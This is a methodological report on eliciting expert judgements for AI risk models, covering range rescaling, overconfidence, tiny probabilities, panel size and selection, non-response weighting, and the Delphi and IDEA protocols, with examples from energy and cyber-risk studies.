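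Since one expert may be 60% confident and another 85%, analysts have to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. The usual way is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper limits, c is the stated confidence and t is the target, then

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × t/c

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × t/c

If an expert gives a best guess of 100 and is 70% confident in a range from 60 to 180, the analyst gets a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The lower distance grows from 40 to 51 and the upper from 80 to 103, so the 90% range is about 49 to 203.

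This convention probably stretches the range too little. It assumes that each extra percentage point of confidence widens the range by the same amount, but in a bell curve the last few points widen it much more than the earlier ones, because the tails are thin. If each side of the expert's distribution were half of a bell curve, the multiplier would be about 1.59 and the range would run from about 37 to 227. An analyst worried about overconfidence can use this wider range, or show the expert the stretched range and ask whether it looks right.

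The method can give impossible values when the quantity is itself a probability near 0 or 1. Murray and colleagues need many such probabilities, because their model includes the chance that an attacker succeeds at each stage. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5%, with a range from 1% to 20% and 60% confidence. Stretching the range to 90% confidence, by a factor of 0.9/0.6, gives −1% to 27.5%. With the same confidence and a best guess of 95%, an upper limit of 99% becomes 101%.

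Cutting the range off at 0% removes the negative number but leaves values from 0% to 1%, which the expert thought implausible. Including 0% also causes a problem later, because Murray and colleagues' simulation draws a value for each stage thousands of times, and a draw of 0% would make the whole attack impossible in that run.

A better approach is to take the logarithm of the odds, stretch the range on that scale, and convert back to probabilities, which keeps both limits between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. In the example the range becomes 0.4% to 35%. The upper limit has risen from 27.5% to 35% only because the analyst chose a different scale. The mpox forecasts had the same problem, and the remedy is again to show the expert the result.

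### Remedies for overconfidence

Stretching an expert's range helps only if their stated confidence is honest and accurate, and overconfident people overstate it. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues offer an explanation based on two sources of uncertainty. The time it takes to drive to the airport, for example, varies from day to day, and a person may also be wrong about the average. In their experiments, participants gave distributions that roughly matched how much the real quantities varied but were too narrow to account for what the participants didn't know. They knew that they lacked knowledge, but did not know how to reflect that in their distributions.

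Energy analysts try several remedies. Some ask for the extremes first, as Morgan did, to weaken the influence of the current figure. In the mpox study, the peak of a person's distribution did tend to follow the latest published number, even for forecasts seven or eight weeks ahead. That is evidence of the influence, but it doesn't show how much asking for the extremes first widens the ranges.

Analysts also often warn experts about overconfidence and other biases before an elicitation. If Soll and colleagues are right, a warning alone may do little, because people already half know about these biases and the warning doesn't show them how much to widen their ranges. The organisers of the reactor safety study trained their experts on the second attempt, and its reviewers were satisfied. But the organisers had also changed several other things, and the reviewers' approval doesn't show that the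 experts were well calibrated.

The case for breaking a quantity into parts is stronger but indirect. Verdolini and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more overconfident on harder questions, so experts should do better at estimating the cost of an inverter than the cost of solar electricity. Mistakes in recombining the parts can cancel the gain.

Asking experts about two target years, as a couple of energy studies did, can reveal inconsistent answers but not overconfidence. An expert who expects modules to cost 50 to 55 cents in 2030 and 40 to 50 cents in 2050 is consistent but may be far too confident about both.

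In the same body of experiments, overconfidence fell when people repeated a task and received continual feedback. A solar expert making forecasts for 2050 gets no such feedback. AI experts could get some by practising on questions that resolve within months, though skill at those questions may not transfer to forecasting rare disasters.

### Briefing experts on what lies outside their field

Another remedy addresses factors that experts leave out. A battery chemist may give a careful price range based on what the chemistry allows, but forget that a tariff, a lithium shortage or a change in what car buyers want could push the price outside it. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining technical experts' judgements with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread, and going back and forth between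 the two groups.

They tried part of the idea in a pilot. Some forecasters received briefings meant to help them think systematically about policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future, while others received no assistance. Those with briefings gave wider ranges.

Most forecasters need to move in that direction, since reviews of past technology forecasts have found that the true value too often fell outside the range. But wider ranges are not necessarily better calibrated, since a range wide enough to be useless will almost always contain the true value. To know whether the briefings improved calibration, researchers would have to collect many forecasts from both groups, wait for the outcomes and count how often each group's ranges contained them. The briefings might also have made people generally nervous, leading them to widen every range by the same amount,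 including those already wide enough. Researchers could test for this by comparing how much the ranges widened on questions where policy matters a great deal and on questions where it hardly matters.

The approach suits AI forecasts about use and harm better than forecasts about benchmark scores. A machine-learning researcher estimating how many companies will replace their call centres by 2030 needs to think about labour law, customers' patience and the cost of changing old software. These matter much less for estimating next year's best score on a mathematics benchmark.

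### Very small probabilities

Energy analysts mostly work with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and seldom need a probability below 5%, but safety regulators do. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers can estimate such a rate from records of how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe, and tests by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that people's estimates depend enormously on how the question is asked.

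In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Several hundred members of the public, recruited online, answered the same questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the public's answers in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Their first answers fell between those of the other two groups. The researchers then asked the same people again, after showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as death by lightning at about 1 in 300,000. This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

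| Group and format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, without examples | 5% | 2% |
| Public, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first estimate corresponds to an average of 160 million deaths and the second to about 270. A government that weighed costs against benefits would choose very different policies depending on which estimate it used.

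The lower answers are not necessarily better. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability on the new list. These people seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". The percentage answers may not be literal either. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, spoke optimistically about AI but still put the chance of extinction at around 15%. Someone who means "unlikely" will say 1% or 2% if they think of 1% as the smallest ordinary percentage, and 1 in 10 million if they are looking at a list of freak accidents.

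It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people reading a risk generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than the equivalent "5%". If that also holds for people who produce the numbers, someone who wants to convey a small risk will need a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage. For probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, the same work recommends frequencies, but it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures because their denominators differ. It is easier to compare "3 in 10 million" with "200 in 10 million" than "1 in 3.3 million" with "1 in 50,000".

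Survey designers can prevent some careless answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question with a line from 0% to 100%, and with a version of that line on which a magnifier appeared when people clicked. Both lines reduced the number of people who answered 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among those less comfortable with numbers. That matters for AI risk because a respondent who types 0% may mean only "very unlikely". The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* define 0% as certainty that the event will never happen, and no evidence could change the mind of someone who means 0% literally.

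As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test with examples on specialists or superforecasters. Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, and many AI specialists had settled on a figure before the tournament, so both groups would probably move less than the public did. But the public's answers fell so far that a much smaller effect could still lower the specialists' 3% to something like 0.1%. Until someone runs the test, nobody can tell how much of the gap between specialists and superforecasters comes from their beliefs about AI and how much from their habits with small numbers.

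Researchers can test which format is more accurate by asking about rare events whose frequencies are known. Karger demonstrated this on Rodriguez by asking how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The examples in the survey had lowered the public's estimates, so examples can move answers in either direction. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

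Such results are hard to carry over to AI because insurers and health agencies count deaths from stings every year, but there is no comparable count of extinctions. Karger suggests approaching the problem gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now, when the old frequency is still relevant but technology may have changed it. In the meantime, he advises people who use these forecasts in models to add uncertainty to account for how the question was asked.

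Breaking a catastrophe into steps avoids some of the trouble, because each step can have a probability that people are used to handling. Five steps with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of about 1 in 3 million, which few people could estimate directly. This works only if the analyst asks for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Attackers who manage the first step are likely to be skilled, as are the AI systems helping them, so the later steps become more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other four then has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 1 in 320, or 10,000 times higher. The steps also describe only one route to disaster, so the analyst has to add the probability of the others, including any that nobody has thought of.

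## Choosing the experts and how to interview them

Once analysts have settled the questions and the answer format, they have to decide whom to ask and how many people they need. Averaging more experts' answers cancels out individual mistakes only when the experts make different ones. Solar engineers read the same papers and look at the same price charts, so a misleading chart will probably mislead most of them, and asking ten more will mostly repeat the error.

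### How many independent opinions a panel contains

The correlation between two experts' errors, r, is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same mistake. Suppose that every expert's error has the same variance, σ² (a measure of how large the errors tend to be), and that every pair of experts has the same correlation. The average of n experts' estimates then has an error variance of

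σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k fully independent experts has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as useful as the panel:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, k approaches 1/r. At r = 0.3, no panel can be worth more than 3.33 independent experts, however large it is.

| Experts on the panel | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.6 |
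|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 163 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general form of the problem and also found that the upper limits tend to be very low. The energy panels that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed ranged from three experts, in a solar study, to 163, in a wind study. The average was 18, and 56% of the studies had more than 12. If r is 0.3, a panel of 18 provides almost 90% of the precision of an unlimited panel. Expanding it to 163, the size of the wind panel, would add the equivalent of about a third of one independent expert.

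Nobody knows r before an elicitation, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Analysts can measure r only where they have many past forecasts and their outcomes. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. The formula also assumes that all the experts are equally good and that the analyst takes a simple average. If one expert is much better than the rest, finding that person helps more than the table suggests.

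The formula also applies only to the experts' best estimates, and the width of their ranges may behave differently. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert judgements with the true values and found that the errors in experts' medians were modestly correlated. There was much less correlation in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value. Larger panels had better statistical accuracy but larger percentage errors, probably because a few experts miss by enormous amounts and a larger panel is more likely to include one of them.

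The table also shows why a panel's variety matters more than its size. Four experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide slightly more information than 18 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Verdolini and colleagues therefore advise analysts to diversify a panel before enlarging it. A large panel can still show how opinion varies within a field and let analysts compare subgroups. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gives a precise picture of what AI researchers believe, but a much less precise estimate of when machines will be able to do every task, because the researchers could all be wrong in the same way.

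### How employers and regions affect energy forecasts

Just over half the energy studies had at least one participant each from universities, government and industry. Seven had nobody from government, five had nobody from industry and three had nobody from universities. Some of these gaps were deliberate. Analysts interested in breakthroughs tended to ask academics and government scientists, while those interested in the current state of a technology sometimes asked only people in industry.

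The choice of experts can change the results a great deal. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *Descriptive statistics*, analysed three US and European elicitations on the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After they controlled for differences between the experts and the studies, industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher. Americans' median estimates were 22% lower than Europeans'. The experts also expected each doubling of public research spending to cut costs by 8%. At that rate, replacing industry experts with academics would lower the forecast by about as much as a tenfold increase in public research spending.

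An analyst has no easy way to tell which group to trust more. People in the nuclear industry may expect high costs because they have seen projects overrun, or because they know less about new reactor designs. Academics may know the designs well but have no experience building reactors. Averaging the two groups' estimates hides the disagreement and makes the result depend on how many people from each group agreed to take part.

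In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016) analyzed 16 elicitations in which 169 experts had estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture. They measured each expert's uncertainty by subtracting the 10th percentile estimate from the 90th and dividing the result by the median, so that they could compare cheap technologies with expensive ones. They then used regressions to separate the effects of the expert's employer and region, the technology, the research budget and how the study collected answers.

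Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts did, and nuclear specialists accounted for most of the difference. Public-sector experts also tended to be less confident than those in industry, though this result was weaker. Europeans' ranges were 12% narrower than Americans', mainly because of biofuels. The technology made a larger difference. Compared with ranges for solar power, those for carbon capture were 63% wider and those for the other three technologies were 17% to 19% wider. Larger research budgets were associated with wider ranges for solar power and narrower ones for biofuels.

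The direction of the bias also depended on the technology. Academics gave lower best-case costs than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels. The two groups did not differ appreciably on solar power. Nemet and colleagues suggest that companies had built so many solar farms that academics and industry experts had a similar idea of the cost, whereas few people in either region had recent experience of building reactors.

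Nemet and colleagues recommend always using a mixed panel, since analysts cannot predict which technologies will divide the experts. They also note that Americans and academics give wider ranges, but they advise against filling a panel with these groups to make it look less overconfident, because the panel would lose what other experts know.

### Interviewing in person

The way analysts collected the answers had the largest effect of any study design choice. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. Their ranges were wider for all five technologies, although the difference was not statistically significant for bioelectricity.

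Suppose an expert filling in an online form gives a median of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a range of 8 to 14 cents. A range 33% wider would run from 6 to 14 cents. It widens only at the bottom because interviews lowered the best-case costs without raising the worst-case ones. An interviewer seems to help experts imagine how a technology might succeed more than how it might fail.

The online studies were careful. The Harvard team's online nuclear survey taught experts to use percentiles and showed them how often physicists had been overconfident about the speed of light. It asked for the 90th and 10th percentiles before the median, then led the experts through six steps in which they imagined the true value falling outside their range. An interviewer may still do better because they can notice a glib answer and follow up.

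The size of the effect is open to doubt. Nemet and colleagues note that experts who agree to an interview may already take a broad view of uncertainty. They also recorded the interview mode once per study, so the comparison rests on 16 studies, not 169 separate choices, and other differences between the research teams could account for part of the effect. None of the studies assigned experts at random to an interview or a form, which is the experiment Nemet and colleagues recommend. A wider range is also an improvement only if the original was too narrow, although experts' ranges usually are.

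AI researchers mostly use online surveys, partly because interviews take far more of the organisers' time. Some of an interviewer's work can be automated. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, checked whether each person's probabilities added up to 100% and whether their forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were consistent with their overall forecast. When a check failed, they contacted the person and offered a chance to revise. The revisions made little difference to the group's results. Such checks catch contradictions but not overconfidence, which a good interviewer would also test for by asking what could make the answer wrong.

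### Finding people who understand both AI and the harm

Energy analysts can usually find people who have spent their careers on the thing they want to forecast, but there are far fewer such people for AI risk. To estimate how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an expert should understand laboratory work, the model's abilities and the people who might try. A microbiologist who last used a chatbot two years ago may underestimate how much current models can help, while an AI researcher may overestimate it because they don't realise how much laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody writes down.

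Jackson and colleagues identify five research traditions that AI risk modelling needs to combine, including reactor safety, cybersecurity and the study of cause and effect, because none is sufficient alone. Organisers can divide a problem so that each specialist answers only part of it, as the cyberattack models do by splitting an attack into steps. But somebody still has to judge how the parts fit together, and the specialists need to know enough about AI to understand what they should assume.

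A field with few specialists also produces small and uneven panels. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, received only 53 responses despite extensive outreach. The organisers invited similar numbers of people from each part of the field, but some parts had much lower response rates than others. Respondents could also forward the survey to colleagues, so a few professional networks may have supplied many of the answers, and colleagues who share a view would then be counted as independent opinions.

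Laboratory staff are the hardest group to handle. They see results months before anyone else, which makes their knowledge valuable on questions such as how well the next model will perform. But many own shares in their employers, whose value may depend on how quickly people expect AI to improve, and they may also lose money if governments come to see AI as dangerous. A chief executive who has publicly promised a breakthrough also has a reputation to protect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaders of the top laboratories as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel's experts expected it later. Those leaders had the best information and the largest stakes, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which explained their optimism.

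People at safety organisations can also be biased. They usually join because they already think the danger is serious, and their organisation's funding may depend on others agreeing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that AI researchers' judgement could be biased in either direction. Understanding the technical difficulties of controlling AI might raise their estimates of the risk, but people who choose a career in building AI may be those who worry about it least.

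It makes sense for organisers to include experts with a stake in the subject, because very few other people know much about it. Organisers should record each expert's employer and financial interests, publish results by group, and ask people about things their position helps them to know. An engineer at a laboratory, for example, is a good source on how the next model will perform, but has less of an advantage in estimating how many criminals will use it and more reason to prefer a low answer.

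### How recent AI panels recruited

The organisers of the expert panel LEAP tried to recruit the people a government would be likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues drew up separate lists for four groups:

- computer scientists, from the most cited authors and the writers of top-rated conference papers
- economists, from the most cited authors on AI and technology, people who had attended economics conferences on AI, and an existing panel of prominent economists
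- industry staff, from contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies
- policy specialists, from the staff of institutions that work on AI

They also let invitees recommend others, who had to meet the criteria for one of the groups or have enough academic citations. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts. Policy specialists were the largest group, with 119, and economists the smallest, with 68. Of the 76 people from industry, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

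Recruiting was hardest in industry, where 3.5% of the people listed took part, compared with 11% of policy specialists. Overall, excluding recommended people, 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part, or about 7%.

Karger and colleagues had a lower response rate, perhaps because their survey took eight hours on average. They contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry staff and AI policy specialists, and 147 (3%) finished. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often male than those on the original lists, and only 35% were from North America, compared with 55% on the lists. The researchers had a separate category for very well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two of them were in the final sample of 69.

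### Do the people who refuse think differently?

A low response rate does no harm if the people who refuse would have given similar answers. Organisers can check for differences by comparing what they know about respondents and those who refused. Murphy and colleagues found that respondents had only slightly less experience than invitees. But 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective Altruism is a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and some of its members focus on AI catastrophes. The researchers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of top laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

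The researchers corrected for this with raking, a method pollsters use. They adjusted how much each respondent counted, one characteristic at a time, repeating this until the weighted sample resembled the original list on every characteristic. A laboratory employee then counted for about twice as much as before, and someone with ties to Effective Altruism for about half as much. This did not meaningfully change the results. Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists by experience and region, which also had little effect on most results, although some long-range employment forecasts changed noticeably.

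Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers know about. It assumes that the laboratory staff who answered resemble those who didn't. If the people working on the most advanced models are too busy to answer, or their employers forbid it, doubling the weight of their colleagues' answers will not recover the missing knowledge.

Another approach is to follow up with people who refused. An early survey of AI experts, now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), tried this because its organisers feared that sceptics were ignoring it. One conference speaker had declined, saying the questionnaire was biased and ignored the failure of AI research. The organisers emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to press them for answers, but only three replied. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group, so the organisers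 found no sign that sceptics were staying away. However, the 25 who still did not answer are the most likely to be hostile to the questions, and their views remain unknown.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes the most detailed case that self-selection has not distorted a large survey. AI Impacts runs the surveys that Grace and colleagues published, and the *FAQ* replies to critics who suspect that people worried about AI were more eager to take part. For the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they saw questions about extinction.

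Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the overall figure, but weaker evidence that 5% is a considered estimate, since people who have barely thought about a subject may choose 5% because it sounds small.

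Some groups were less likely than others to answer the survey. Women answered at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the average rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate may have led the survey to understate concern about AI.

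Smaller surveys have less protection against bias in who replies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, with an estimated response rate of 10%. Its author acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The paper reports results separately for academia, industry and AI safety, so readers can see how much the AI safety group affects the overall figure, but not whether the respondents in each group are typical of it.

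### Generalists or specialists

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by asking superforecasters. They are much easier to recruit, as 38 of the 54 whom Karger and colleagues approached finished the survey. They also seem to take more care. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of LEAP's first surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert, and superforecasters were nearly twice as likely to write more than 100 words explaining a forecast. Few superforecasters depend on AI companies for their income. But many earned their reputation in a tournament on geopolitics, and the skills useful for predicting elections may not help much with a technology that has no precedent.

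*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favors superforecasters' estimates of the risk of biological catastrophes over specialists'. It argues that people with low estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what other groups would forecast, and that people with high estimates showed signs of general pessimism. It also cites a study of development projects in which superforecasters estimated the ranges of likely effects better than academics did, but it calls the evidence scant. Predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting a pandemic, and the development projects had results within nine years. Both groups' scores on AI questions are more relevant, though they cover only short periods.

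The choice between experts and superforecasters has often mattered less for AI than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did, and that the four expert groups rarely differed significantly from one another. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with those within them. On average, economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 a probability of 39% and superforecasters gave it 45%, while the middle half of AI specialists ranged from about 17% to 60%. The groups differed more on the economic effects of rapid progress. If progress were rapid, the median AI specialist expected the US economy to be growing by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%.

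Agreement between groups is weak evidence that they are right. In Cooke's data, agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Superforecasters will often read what the specialists have published before answering a question about AI, and may reach the same answer for that reason.

Even so, a mixed panel can be more informative than a panel drawn from either group alone. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, and both groups are equally accurate. Eighteen specialists then provide as much information as 1.9 independent experts, while nine specialists and nine superforecasters provide as much as 3.1. If the superforecasters rely so heavily on the specialists' work that the correlation between the groups rises to 0.4, the mixed panel provides only as much as 2.1. Organisers of a mixed panel should therefore collect the superforecasters'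 first answers before showing them what the specialists said.

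## Discussion among experts and whether to seek agreement

Experts who have answered privately can still learn from one another. A solar engineer may not have heard about a factory that a colleague visited last month, and someone who misread a question may notice only after seeing the other answers. But people can also agree for bad reasons, such as deference to the most senior person. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are procedures for letting experts compare views while limiting that deference.

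### The Delphi method

In a traditional Delphi study, the experts never speak to one another:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send back a summary of all the answers, with the reasons but without names.
3. Each expert reads the summary and either keeps or revises their own answer.
4. The organisers repeat the second and third steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over.

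Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, because nobody knows which answer is the professor's, but it does not always work. Overcoming Bias' *Weighing Scientists* quotes a critic who thinks that participants often move towards the supposed leading experts instead of the strongest arguments. In a small field, people may recognise a colleague's reasoning without seeing a name.

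Delphi usually aims for consensus, and this is one of the standard criticisms of it. An expert who sees that most of the panel answered 4 may change a 2 to a 3 without any new evidence, which makes the answers look more certain. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Cooke replies that many criticisms of Delphi concern misuse of the method, not the method itself.

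### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps the private answers but adds a conversation. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify the questions with the organisers, and then each makes a private estimate. They may consult anyone except the other participants.
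2. **Discuss.** Each expert receives a chart of everyone's estimates, labelled with codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second private estimate, which need not be any closer to the others.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. They leave out anyone who dropped out after the first round.

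Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to withhold background data until the discussion, because experts who see a figure early tend to give estimates close to it.

They illustrate the protocol with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert except one, codenamed LouLou, gave a best guess of 0.5 or less. LouLou's guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, only LouLou and two other experts changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

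The organisers could have got most of this improvement by taking the median, which one extreme answer hardly affects. But they would not have known whether LouLou had made a mistake or had seen an outbreak the others had missed. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise organisers to discuss outliers and remove only those that are clearly impossible.

One question about starfish proves little, but other evidence also favours discussion. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always beat those of individual experts, and that discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of environmental risks in New Zealand bays, found that working in groups made experts more consistent but less certain. Since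 most experts are overconfident, some loss of certainty is probably an improvement.

The two procedures differ most in how they treat disagreement that remains after discussion. In a Delphi study that aims for consensus, it is a reason to hold another round, while in the IDEA protocol it is part of the result, because the discussion is meant only to clarify the questions, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The protocol also covers only questions of fact. New data might change the minds of experts who disagree about how many attacks will succeed, but data alone will not settle a disagreement about who should pay for the damage.

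AI researchers have used the IDEA protocol mainly for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed security experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks, let the experts discuss their answers, and combined the estimates mathematically.

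The work grew quickly in the larger project that followed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts went through two rounds. One model of a ransomware attack had ten uncertain factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in the first round, along with written reasons. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. Experts working from home can spread 50 questions over several weeks, but they are unlikely to give the fortieth as much thought as the first.

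### One answer or many

If experts still disagree after discussion, Morgan generally prefers to show decision-makers the range of individual judgements. When experts have different theories of how something works, a combined distribution may not represent what any of them believes. Agreement reached in a committee can also hide uncertainty. Morgan and two colleagues asked individual climate scientists how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air that mostly cool the planet, affect the climate. The range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2007 looks too narrow compared with the scientists' answers. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, likewise notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents report.

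Morgan's firmest rule is never to combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, in which doubling an input doesn't double the output. Suppose an attack needs five steps to succeed. One expert thinks each step has a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and another thinks 50%. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts by the first expert's estimates and 3.1% of the time by the second's, which average about 1.6%. If the analyst instead averages the experts' estimates for each step first, giving 30%, the result is 0.24%, less than a sixth as high. Running each expert's numbers through the model separately avoids this problem.

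The argument for giving a single answer is that someone has to act on it. Verdolini and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who receives every expert's distribution may be overwhelmed by the information and fall back on personal biases. A minister, for example, could easily choose the expert whose view suits the budget. Verdolini and colleagues also accept that combining views can do harm in decisions about unlikely events with large consequences, such as whether to seed a hurricane. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the combined estimate alongside the individual ones. This partly addresses both concerns, although a busy minister may read only the combined estimate.

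Verdolini and colleagues also describe a middle course of testing the decision against the whole range of expert opinion. Suppose a regulator is worried about a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. Requiring safeguards would cost $200 million a year and prevent 80% of such attacks, while banning the AI model would cost $1.5 billion a year and prevent them all. Three experts disagree about the yearly chance of an attack, and the table gives the expected total cost of each policy in millions of dollars.

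| Expert | Chance of attack | Do nothing | Require safeguards | Ban the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | 220 | 1,500 |
| B | 5% | 500 | 300 | 1,500 |
| C | 30% | 3,000 | 800 | 1,500 |

Safeguards are the cheapest policy if B or C is right, and cost only $120 million more than doing nothing if A is right. They are cheapest for any chance between 2.5% and 65%, so the regulator doesn't need the experts to agree on a number. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that analysts may do best to keep differing judgements separate and examine how each affects the assessment.

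This works less well when the experts' estimates fall on either side of a threshold that changes which policy is best. If a ban cost only $500 million, it would be the best policy for any chance above 15%. B would then favour safeguards and C a ban, and the regulator would have to decide whom to believe or how cautious to be. Some decision-makers plan for the most pessimistic expert, but this lets one person with extreme views determine the policy and gives people who want a particular outcome a reason to exaggerate.

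### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply the Delphi method to AI risk. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

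For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
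| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

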